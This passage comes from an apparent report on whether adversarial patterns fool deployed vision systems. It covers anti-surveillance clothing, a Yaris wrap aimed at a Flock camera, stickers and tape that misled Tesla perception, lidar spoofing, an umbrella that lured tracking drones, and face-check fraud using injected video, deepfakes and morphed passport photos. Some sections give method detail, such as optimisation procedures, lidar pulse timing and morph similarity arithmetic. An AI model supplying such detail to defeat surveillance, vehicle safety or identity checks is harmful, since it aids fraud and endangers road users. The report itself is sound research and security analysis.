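The other gap is between simulation and printed fabric. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reported in June that testing printed fabric on physical cameras was still a goal. In August, Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) called the results promising but described "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". hamradio.my lists some likely reasons: cloth folds as people walk, fine detail disappears at a distance, and an ordinary print doesn't hide body heat from a thermal camera. The products (a T-shirt, a sweatshirt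 and a neck gaiter) also cover less of the body than the simulated garment, so the 61.7% figure doesn't apply to them.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

In the best-known physical test, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen later told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," as quoted by TechSpot.

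The video showed weaker results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera's software was more than 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if this confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower it below that. The camera still detected the car with its body wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

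This fits what Di and colleagues suspected about their Peugeot, that detectors could still recognise it by the parts without film. But covering the windows both added more of the computed pattern and hid a feature that makes a car look like a car. The team would have had to repeat the drive with plain film over the windows to find out which change mattered.

The result still matters because, if Swearingen is right about the threshold, a car that Flock's software misses leaves no photograph for anyone to check. An ordinary surveillance camera keeps recording regardless of what its software detects, so a person can watch the footage later. But a human observer could hardly overlook the wrapped Yaris, which Carscoops thought would be easy to pick out of a million cars.

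### Patterns for number plates

A plate reader has to find the plate in the picture and then read its characters. A pattern can interfere with either step and be much smaller than a full car wrap. Benn Jordan, a musician who makes videos about technology, has developed adversarial plate stickers that are far less conspicuous than the Yaris. Carscoops calls them a "potential loophole" but gives no success rate. DeFlockILM, a campaign site that opposes the cameras in Wilmington, North Carolina, makes a stronger claim in the title of its account of his work, *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026). Without a published success rate for a known camera at a known distance, readers cannot judge how often a sticker would defeat a plate reader on the road.

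A driver who uses a pattern to defeat plate readers takes a legal risk that someone wearing a patterned shirt usually doesn't, because many places make it an offence to obscure a plate. Going by the title of Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026), Flock's system doesn't depend on the plate alone, so defeating the plate reader may not be enough to avoid surveillance.

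The clothing designer Kate Rose prints her clothes with what look like number plates, to fill plate readers' databases with rubbish rather than to hide the wearer. One of the plates spells out the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects people against unreasonable searches. According to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*, a plate reader that films someone wearing the clothes records the fake plates. This hardly needs a computed pattern, because the software is designed to do roughly that: read anything that looks like a plate.

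### Weckert's shirt

The German artist Simon Weckert made a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. Software there classifies people's behaviour as normal or suspicious. The shirt costs $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*.

Using code that academic researchers had released, Weckert trained the pattern against YOLO, the family of public detectors that also appears in Swearingen's tests. The program optimised the pattern by adjusting it repeatedly until the detector no longer found the person wearing it.

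In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter tried the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box around him and labelled it "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He didn't describe doing the same with an ordinary shirt, which would have shown how much of the effect came from hiding his torso.

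Weckert (2026), in *Digital Camouflage*, does not claim that the shirt works on the Berlin police system. He says that outsiders cannot check, and that the work is meant in part to expose this secrecy. Swearingen extracted a model from a working camera, which shows that outsiders can sometimes check. Doing so would be harder in Berlin because, as Weckert notes, even the manufacturer's name is secret.

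### Schneier's objection and the makers' answers

On 6 August 2026, the day before the noRecognition launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that he feared clothing designed to fool face recognition was "mostly security theater", meaning something that makes people feel safer without protecting them. In the post, *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he argues that nobody should trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a tested pattern might stop working when the operator installs a new version of the software. His reasons also apply to the other patterns in this section.

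In 2021 Biometric Update reported on a study by researchers from Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere, who found that real-world testing in this field was "minimal" and often an afterthought. Adversarial Apparel nonetheless markets its *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* as "Untraceable". The makers of face-recognition software aren't neutral either. When the Italian label Cap_able said that its knitwear hid people from such systems, the vendor NtechLab replied that its technology worked anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*.

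The artist Adam Harvey's notes on his work support the second point. His HyperFace pattern, from the mid-2010s, used false faces to distract a face detector. Harvey now says that it applies only to one older detection algorithm and doesn't make anyone invisible to face recognition. The computed pattern on Di and colleagues' Peugeot also lost some of its effect with each newer version of YOLO. An update can weaken a pattern without targeting it, because the designers fitted the pattern to one set of weights, which the update replaces.

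None of the makers seems to have answered Schneier directly, but their statements elsewhere partly answer him. Weckert largely agrees with him. According to his page, results vary with the model, distance, angle and lighting, and the shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems* (Dorn, 2026) quotes him calling it "an art project – not a security product". Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, mentioned "the practicality of protection" to Hill (2026), in *‘Adversarial clothing’*, but he also values the clothes as a public statement and a way to start a debate, purposes they can serve whether or not they fool a camera.

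Swearingen, who does claim that his patterns work, has a more technical answer. He tests them on many models and keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them. The secrecy may help a pattern stay effective longer, but it also prevents the independent testing that Schneier asks for. It ends once customers wear the clothes, because every camera they pass collects pictures of the pattern. Swearingen plans to generate a separate pattern for each buyer, which would make retraining harder. But a successful test of one hoodie would then be little evidence that another works, and a human investigator can easily follow a one-of-a-kind hoodie from camera to camera.

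Schneier's warning seems right for anyone who would be in danger if the pattern failed, but it matters much less for someone who wears the pattern mainly to protest publicly against the cameras.

### Crimes with a computed pattern

Neither the news coverage of noRecognition and Weckert's shirt nor Schneier's post mentions anyone using a computed pattern to commit or hide a crime. This is weaker evidence than a search of court and police records would provide, because those records might contain a case that no reporter or blogger has noticed.

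One of Schneier's readers mentioned McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two banks in Pittsburgh in 1995 without a disguise, apparently believing that lemon juice on his face would make it invisible to video cameras. Informants recognised him when a television news programme showed his picture, and the police arrested him less than an hour after the broadcast. Lemon juice is not a computed pattern, but a shirt printed with one would not have saved him either, because it acts on the software and leaves intact the recording from which people recognised him.

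A computed pattern would be more useful to a burglar if a camera sent alerts or saved footage only when its software detected a person. The intruder whom Thys and colleagues imagined in 2019 would benefit in this way.

### Is a protester an attacker?

Someone who wears Weckert's shirt past a lawful police camera because they object to the camera is neither a criminal nor a state, so they don't meet the current test for hostility. But if the shirt works, the operator's software fails in the same way as it would if a burglar wore it.

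That is a reason to count the protester. Security engineers generally call anyone who tries to make a system fail an attacker, whatever the motive, and the operator needs the same defence either way. But most people who hear of an "attack" on a police camera will picture a crime. If the count included protesters, an operator could cite lawful dissent as evidence of a criminal threat. Police already tend to regard avoiding cameras as suspicious. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a case of improvised evasion in London, where a man covered his face to avoid a scan and officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order.

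The narrower reading is better for judging whether criminals or states use adversarial examples, and no case in this section meets it. That reading depends on the wearer's hostile purpose, so a burglar who wore the same $77 shirt to get past an alarm camera would count.

On the broader reading, many more people could pass that test. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, reports that opponents of the cameras are trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. Weckert photographed and filmed his shirt at Kottbusser Tor itself. Swearingen's clothes alone have more than a thousand backers, so somebody will probably walk past a working camera in a computed pattern, if nobody has already.

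A confirmed case needs proof that a system in service missed someone because of the pattern. Weckert doesn't claim this even for his own shirt. The Yaris comes closest, but Carscoops doesn't say whether the Flock camera was in service. If the team had set it up for the video, the drive was a demonstration with no victim. If it was a working police camera, and Flock or the police confirmed that the wrap had stopped it from triggering, this would be the first confirmed case on the broader reading.

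## Attacks that researchers have shown on real cars and drones

It is unclear whether the Flock camera that filmed the wrapped Yaris was in service. The same question comes up more often with cars and drones, because security researchers buy them, attack them on private ground and publish the video.

An attack on a car sold to the public tests the whole product, including the software that checks the model's output and decides what the car does, while a laboratory attack on a model tests only the model. If the attack succeeds, other cars with the same hardware and software probably have the same flaw. It doesn't show that anyone hostile has used the flaw, which would mean attacking a car or drone that someone else was relying on.

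A purchased car running its ordinary software should count as a deployed system, because the deployment requirement is meant to exclude results on a model on its own. Researchers' attacks on such cars, however, were not hostile.

### Lane stickers on a Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes several attacks by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese internet company Tencent. The team had already used a software vulnerability, since fixed, to take over a Tesla's Autopilot computer. This let them feed their own pictures into its neural networks and read the results.

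The team first attacked the windscreen wipers. Tesla used a network that scored the picture from one camera between 0 and 1 for the presence of water. The team couldn't calculate the network's gradient, and each query to the car took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need very many queries. They therefore used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with 50 random noise patterns and tries each on the car. It then moves every pattern partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best that any of them has found. After several rounds, the rain score of a dry picture had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although the picture looked almost the same. In a physical test, they showed a computed texture on a television in front of the car, and the wipers came on.

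The attacks on lane recognition were more serious. Tencent Keen Security Lab first used optimisation to find patches that would make the network miss a lane line. The patches worked on the road, but they were so conspicuous that the team expected any driver to notice them. The team suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines, so it could recognise a lane even when little of the line was visible.

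The team then exploited that strength. Adding three small squares to a picture made the network detect a lane with high confidence. When the team put small stickers on the ground at a junction, the car, steering itself, followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic, which could have caused a head-on crash. The team describes no search or calculation for placing the stickers, so this attack was apparently improvised. Their most elaborate optimisation was for the attack that switched on the wipers.

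Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. In this reply, Tesla disputed the likely harm but not that the software misread the road. Its argument depends on the driver reacting within seconds in the middle of a junction.

### Tape on a speed-limit sign

In February 2020 the antivirus company McAfee published 18 months of work on road signs. Its researchers first computed stickers that made their own classifier, which read signs through a webcam, read a 35 mph sign as 45. The classifier still read the sign correctly when they put stickers in random places, so the calculation mattered.

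They then put computed stickers on a 35 mph speed limit sign and tested it with two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. The display showed a limit of 85. The researchers removed stickers to see when the misreading would stop, but it continued even with just one strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3.

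One of the researchers owned a Tesla whose cruise control could take its speed from signs. When he switched it on near the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. He braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only when the driver first engaged the cruise control, by double-tapping the lever. Fortune (2020) reported that nobody was hurt and that McAfee did not regard the problem as a serious risk to motorists.

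The strip of tape only just passes the optimisation test for an adversarial example. The researchers found it through a crude search, trying versions on the car and keeping what worked. The striped trucks would also have passed if their stripes had been chosen this way. But someone could put the same tape on the sign without any search, and the sign would look identical.

A Mobileye spokesperson rejected the label for another reason, saying that the changes could also confuse a human eye, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. The objection is partly fair, because a longer middle bar does make a 3 look more like an 8. But it is too narrow as a definition, since the stop-sign stickers of 2017 were also visible to people.

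McAfee also tested a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera, which read the sign correctly, though McAfee described this testing as very limited. An attack shown on one version of a product may not work on another, so the claim that "Teslas" misread taped signs was already too broad in 2020.

### Computed stickers against four production cars

Both teams worked on one make of car, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, studied how well published attacks work on ordinary cars more broadly. They borrowed or rented four of these five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which car gave which result.

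Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that aim to hide a sign, including one from Eykholt's group. All three had already worked on models other than the ones their designers had used. The cars' models were secret, so Wang and colleagues computed each pattern against two public detectors as surrogates, then stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car could read both signs and the others only one, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright sun, and checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display when it should have.

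In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers failed every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, they hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for patterns transferred from one model to another. One of the two successes came from the attack by Eykholt's group, whose paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%.

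Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. If a car remembers signs in this way, the stickers have to hide the sign every time the camera might detect it.

Suppose the camera gets ten chances to read a stop sign, and the stickers defeat it 90% of the time. If the chances were independent, the sign would stay hidden through all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Memory instead helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the attack has to work only once. With a 10% chance of success each time, it would work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

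But memory can't fully explain these results. None of the stickers worked on the one car that didn't store signs in memory, and the car that was fooled did store them. A simpler explanation may be that patterns computed against public detectors often fail on a manufacturer's own model. The slow speed also gave the cameras far more time than usual to detect each sign, so the stickers might work better in normal traffic.

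Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them.

The two successes are still important because optimised patterns misled the perception system of an ordinary production car through its camera. They don't count as confirmed attacks only because researchers put up the stickers.

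### False echoes for lidar

Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has traveled 60 m, to an object 30 m away and back. If an attacker fires a pulse into the sensor that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the sensor records a point at 15 m. An attacker can add enough false points to make a nonexistent object appear in the data, or move the true points to hide a real object.

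Such an attack can be an adversarial example if the attacker computes where the false points should go. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) took this approach. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that the attack needed a specific pattern of points to trigger a weakness in the neural network that detects obstacles.

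Sato and colleagues then tested nine commercial lidars to see whether an attacker could place points in a chosen pattern. This was feasible on only one, the Velodyne VLP-16, an older sensor that earlier researchers had used almost exclusively. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't know when to fire. Even on the VLP-16, the calculation had become less useful, because an improved spoofer could inject more than 6,000 points, up from about 200. That is enough to draw the shape of a car or a person, so an attacker can put a false object just ahead of the car without exploiting a weakness in the detector.

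Researchers now mostly attack newer lidars by firing pulses much faster than the lidar does, without synchronising with it, which replaces the true points in that direction with noise. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper for a 2025 security conference. An infrared camera located the lidar by its laser light, and a motor kept the attacking beam on it from about 110 m away as the car approached at up to 60 km/h. They aimed to hide a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane.

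With one lidar, a Livox Horizon, the attack made the detector miss the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 m.

The Hesai AT128 sensor is designed to recognise its own pulses, so the researchers fired faster and timed their bursts to keep the laser from overheating. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian every time beyond 40 m and 50% of the time between 20 and 30 m. It also missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 m without an attack, so the 50% is not evidence that the attack still worked at that distance.

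The team tested the whole system on a small development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

This is good evidence that lidar spoofing can cause a crash, but poor evidence about adversarial examples. In these runs, Autoware found obstacles by grouping nearby points into objects by distance, without using a trained model. The attack that hid the inflatable car also didn't require searching for inputs that fool a model, and Sato and colleagues compare it to jamming. The lidar was a commercial product, but the vehicle wasn't a car that customers could buy. Sato and colleagues told several companies about the attack before publishing, and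 they acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own defences.

They also think a car could easily recognise the random points and slow down. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the jammed data is close to random noise and the points contain no information for rebuilding the road.

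*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference on five commercial lidar systems. It hid an object from 5 m away and could switch off two popular sensors. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues returned to carefully designed patterns, this time to attack software that works out a vehicle's position by matching lidar scans. They based the patterns on how that matching works. They also propose a defence that checks the position against the vehicle's motion sensors.

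### A patterned umbrella against tracking drones

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The tracking model compares each new frame with a reference picture of the person and draws a box around the best match. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box is back to its original size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used this behaviour to pull drones towards an umbrella.

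The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone. Its pattern makes the model draw the box around one small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone then moves to

new distance = old distance × (size of the part ÷ size of the person).

If the drone starts 12 m from someone 1.7 m tall, and the model settles on a patch 0.5 m tall, the drone will approach to about 3.5 m.

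Xie and colleagues used gradients to compute their patterns against four public tracking models. For each model they also computed a more advanced pattern, with a cascade of ever smaller shapes to keep the box shrinking as the drone gets closer. They tested umbrellas printed with the advanced patterns for two of the models against a drone they had built, which ran the same models. These umbrellas brought the camera within half a metre in every trial, though for safety a person carried the drone forward by hand.

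The product test used three drones sold to the public, each flown ten times. The only umbrella that worked had a simpler pattern without the cascade. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. The other two drones follow people from only about 2 m, so the longer distances don't apply to them.

| Drone | Within 9 m (net-gun range) | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
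| DJI Neo | n/a | n/a | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | n/a | n/a | 8 of 10 |

In separate demonstrations, the team caught the DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella. Their recording of the DJI controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the pattern, so the drone's approach wasn't a coincidence.

They repeated the flights with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted in ten tests. An umbrella with a similar mix of colours, but with a pattern computed against a different model, also failed. These comparisons are better than most in this field, and they show that the pattern itself mattered.

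They don't show how much the calculation mattered, because the pattern that worked looks like a small standing person. In offline tests on the four public models, patterns of this simpler design scored 33.9% on average, while a plain photograph of the person being followed, printed on the umbrella, scored 36.0% and the advanced patterns scored 53.6%. A stranger's photograph did much worse, but an attacker can print their own. Xie and colleagues don't report flying the commercial drones against a printed photograph. If one had worked as well, an attacker wouldn't need to compute a pattern.

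Still, the umbrella that worked was optimised, it fooled the tracking model through the camera, and the drones were ordinary products. The researchers reported the flaw to DJI and HoverAir, according to their university (UC Irvine, 2026). The university also suggests that criminals could use such an umbrella against police drones, and that people could use one to bring down a stalker's drone. Only the criminals' use would count as hostile under the narrow reading.

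### Has anyone been a victim?

Tesla gave the most direct answer in March 2019, when it said in its reply to Keen Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected by any of the research". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and it didn't explain how it would have recognised an affected customer. The statement also covers only Tesla, up to that date.

McAfee wrote in 2020 that an adversary could feasibly cause harm with an altered sign, but that the work was "highly academic at this time". Sato, Suzuki and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to lidar spoofing on public roads, although their equipment is expensive. Like Wang and Xie, they describe attacks by researchers, and none of these teams mentions an outsider causing a crash or stoppage in the same way.

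That is weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because these teams were testing products, not investigating accidents. No victim appears in the research papers or company statements, but this report is not based on a systematic search of US crash reports for automated vehicles, California's records, recall notices, police files or local news, any of which could contain a case.

People interfere with driverless cars on public streets, for instance by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, but using a cone doesn't require calculating an adversarial example.

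## How criminals get past face recognition

Someone who gets past a bank's face check can make money by opening an account or taking out a loan in another person's name. Courts in China, the Netherlands and the United States have sent people to prison for frauds that targeted face checks. Police, prosecutors and reporters describe criminals using photographs, wigs, face-swapping software and altered phones. None of them describes anyone using a search or calculation to find an input that fools the model that compares faces.

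### The steps of a remote identity check

A bank that opens accounts online can't compare a customer with their passport across a counter. According to eu-LISA's *Biometric Technology Evaluation in the EU*, a policy brief from the agency that runs the EU's shared border and police databases, the bank may instead ask the applicant to send a face image and a picture of an identity document from a phone. The check then usually has four steps:

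1. Capture. The phone's camera records the document and a selfie or short video.
2. Liveness check. Software looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. It may ask the person to blink or turn their head, or look for the texture of paper or a screen.
3. Comparison. A neural network turns the selfie into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and does the same with the photograph on the document. Developers train the network to give similar vectors to two pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors to pictures of different people.
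4. Threshold. The software accepts the applicant if the two vectors are similar enough.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a and b:

s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a bank accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5. Two photographs of the same applicant might score 0.7, and photographs of two strangers might score 0.1.

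An adversarial example against this matcher would be a picture of one person that the network maps to a vector close to someone else's. A criminal can also get past the matcher without causing an error in the network, by giving it two pictures that really do match. This can be done at several points, including enrolment, when an authority first accepts the photograph for a document.

| Attack | Where it enters | What the matcher compares |
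|---|---|---|
| Photograph, screen or mask | In front of the camera | A copy of the victim's face with the victim's photograph |
| Injected video | After the camera, in place of its picture | A prepared video of the victim's face with the victim's photograph |
| Forged document | At the document check | The fraudster's face with the fraudster's own photograph |
| Morph (a blend of two faces) | At enrolment | A genuine face with a photograph that resembles two people |
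| Computed glasses | In front of the camera | A live face, altered to get the victim's vector, with the victim's photograph |

Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) collects laboratory results for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor something false. Against cameras with no defence, the highest success rates were at least 96% for a face printed on paper and at least 98% for a face on a screen. Masks were less successful against ordinary two-dimensional systems, with rigid masks reaching 30% and customised silicone masks, which cost around $3,000 each, reaching 57%.

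The ranking is rough because the rates come from separate studies, but it makes sense. A photograph shows the victim's own face, while a mask is only an imperfect copy. A matcher that recognises the photograph has identified the face correctly, and the liveness check should have caught the attack.

Europol's real-life example of a mask is from 2010, when a young man wore one to board a flight from Hong Kong to Canada disguised as an elderly man. A flight attendant noticed that his hands looked much younger than his face. Europol mentions no face-recognition system in the case, and even if there was one, wearing a mask chosen for its realism is improvised evasion.

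### Animated photographs and a hijacked camera

A tax fraud in Shanghai is the best-documented injection attack. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* draws on prosecutors' statements and a Chinese newspaper report. Two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, had run the fraud since 2018. They had to pass a face check on a government platform before their shell company could issue fake tax invoices to clients.

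They bought personal information and high-definition photographs on the black market. An app turned each photograph into a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth, and a specially prepared phone sent the video to the platform. One suspect explained that "the mobile camera would not start" during the check, so the platform treated the video as live footage of him. According to ID Tech, the phone cost 1,650 yuan, or around $250.

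The invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan ($76 million), which isn't the group's profit. Shine's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan.

The case was hostile, the target was in service, and prosecutors established the method. It fails the other two tests. The camera never recorded anything false because it never started, and the nodding and blinking were ordinary movements of the kind a liveness check looks for. The matcher received the face of the person whose identity the fraudsters had bought, so they had no need to make it misread the face. (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, files one step of the fraud under "Evade AI Model", as an unofficial copy at Prompt Risk DB shows, but that label covers far more than adversarial examples.)

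Sixth Tone's *Scammers Busted Using Face GIFs to Steal From WeChat Accounts* (2020) describes a cruder case in China. Swindlers tricked children into giving away their parents' passwords for WeChat, the messaging and payment app. They then got past its face check with animated stickers of the parents' faces, so here too the images showed the real account holders.

### A wig and a forged licence

ID.me checks identities for US government agencies, partly by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. In 2022 federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driving licences from several states. He obtained $900,000 in unemployment benefits from California, according to The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize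 Fraudster in a Wig* reports at least 78 false claims, of which California granted roughly 68. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison.

The face comparison probably worked, although both headlines suggest that the wig defeated it. The forged licences carried stolen names, and the fraudster wore wigs in his selfies to match the licence photographs. If both pictures showed the same man, the system matched them correctly. The failure was in the licence check, which should have detected the forgery.

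The blog Frank on Fraud goes through the claims one by one. The same man appears repeatedly under new names and with new jobs, including bank teller and property appraiser. Comparing each new selfie with all the earlier ones might have exposed him. A wig would then have been useful as a disguise, though he would still have chosen it by eye rather than computed it to fool the software.

### Face swaps against banks and lenders

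Face-swapping software replaces the face in a picture or video with another person's. The best recent case is from Amsterdam, where a man opened dozens of accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) describes the trial. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who answered an advertisement for a flat and sent copies when asked. For the selfies, he used doctored images of his own face.

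The bank discovered the fraud when one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man. The defendant told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes and that somebody else had made them by controlling his computer remotely. In June 2026 the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and put the number of accounts at 47, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026).

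iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks, adds that the software had blended the woman's eyes and mouth onto the man's face. Police also found chat logs in which he had asked ChatGPT how to bypass the bank's security. He was evidently studying the defences, but asking for advice is not a search against a model. Adjusting the blend according to which selfies the bank accepted would have been one, and with so many applications he had the opportunity. The accounts of the trial don't say that he did this, or whether he showed the images to a camera or injected them.

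The totals in such cases can make face-swapping look more successful than it was. In 2023 Hong Kong police arrested six people who had used stolen identity cards. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports 54 bank accounts and up to 90 loan applications, of which lenders granted four, worth HK$200,000. Police said the group used AI-generated images in at least 20 loan applications, according to the South China Morning Post. Fox News reports that only one of these succeeded, for about $8,900.

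The OECD's incident monitor includes two cases from China. *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, a little over $2,000, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 videos of moving faces to get past face checks. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so these figures are less reliable than those in a court judgment.

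Police in Spain arrested a man in August 2026 who had allegedly tried 38 times to obtain digital certificates, which people use to sign documents online, while posing as 30 different people. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) says he used face-swapping software during live video checks and had built a lighting rig that imitated the security features of genuine documents. The software failed for a moment, and the camera recorded his real face.

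The lighting rig comes closer to deceiving a camera than the injected videos do, because it changed how a physical object looked to the lens. The man may have adjusted it by trial and error. But he used it against the document check, and police did not report that he tuned it against any model.

Police cases don't show how common these attacks are. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) says fraudsters now rely mainly on smartphones to get around banks' customer checks, and exploit online banks' fast sign-up. Europol expects criminals to keep looking for technical ways past biometric checks, but considers manipulation and human error the weakest links.

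The security vendor Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to inject AI-generated images into one institution's loan checks between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about 33 attempts a day, but some may have failed, and Group-IB sells protection against fraud. Entrust, another vendor, reported a 40% annual rise in injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks*. Neither figure shows how the criminals produced the images.

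### Blended faces on identity cards and passports

A fraudster can also alter the photograph on the identity document instead of the selfie. In October 2025, Hong Kong police described a syndicate that had blended its members' faces with the photographs on lost identity cards, according to the South China Morning Post. The members uploaded the altered cards with selfies, passed the checks, and opened accounts and took out loans. Police arrested 22 people and said the case involved more than HK$190 million.

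South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) reports that police had already arrested eight people over the same method that spring. The two investigations cover overlapping periods, so their totals may include some of the same cases. iProov says about 30 of the 44 account applications in the spring case succeeded. In *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications*, Ma reports that experts think banks relied on photographs and couldn't verify applicants' data. If banks could have retrieved the original photograph from the government, they would have had something better to compare with the selfie.

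Blending works for a simple geometrical reason. Take two people whose vectors, each of length 1, have a similarity of c. A vector exactly halfway between them has this similarity to each:

√((1 + c) ÷ 2)

For the two strangers who scored 0.1 with each other, this is √0.55, or about 0.74. Both would pass the bank's threshold of 0.5 against the blend, though neither would pass against the other's photograph. Morphing software usually averages pictures rather than vectors, so the morph's vector won't be exactly halfway between theirs, but it tends to be close to both if the picture contains much of each face. Europol notes that the two people still have to look similar enough for a morph to work on both software and human examiners.

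Passport fraud with morphs starts at the application. Several countries let applicants bring their own photograph, so an accomplice applies with a morph of their own face and the traveller's. The authority then issues a genuine passport that both people can use. The altered photograph is already in the passport when the traveller reaches the border, so they wear no disguise and the camera photographs them as they are.

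A white paper, *Facial morphing* (2019), dates the first known morphing case to 2013, when German police found a morphed photograph laid over the original in a British passport. In 2018, in what was closer to a demonstration than a crime for gain, German activists combined a picture of one of their members with one of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief, and used the result to get an authentic German passport (Busch, *Morphing Attack Detection*, 2023).

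In the Slovenian cases, Albanians bought a package that included a Slovenian passport. Its photograph blended the buyer's face with that of the Slovenian who had applied for it. Biometric Update reports that the buyers were heading to Canada. Busch cites a September 2021 police report of more than 40 morphs detected at Ljubljana airport within 12 months.

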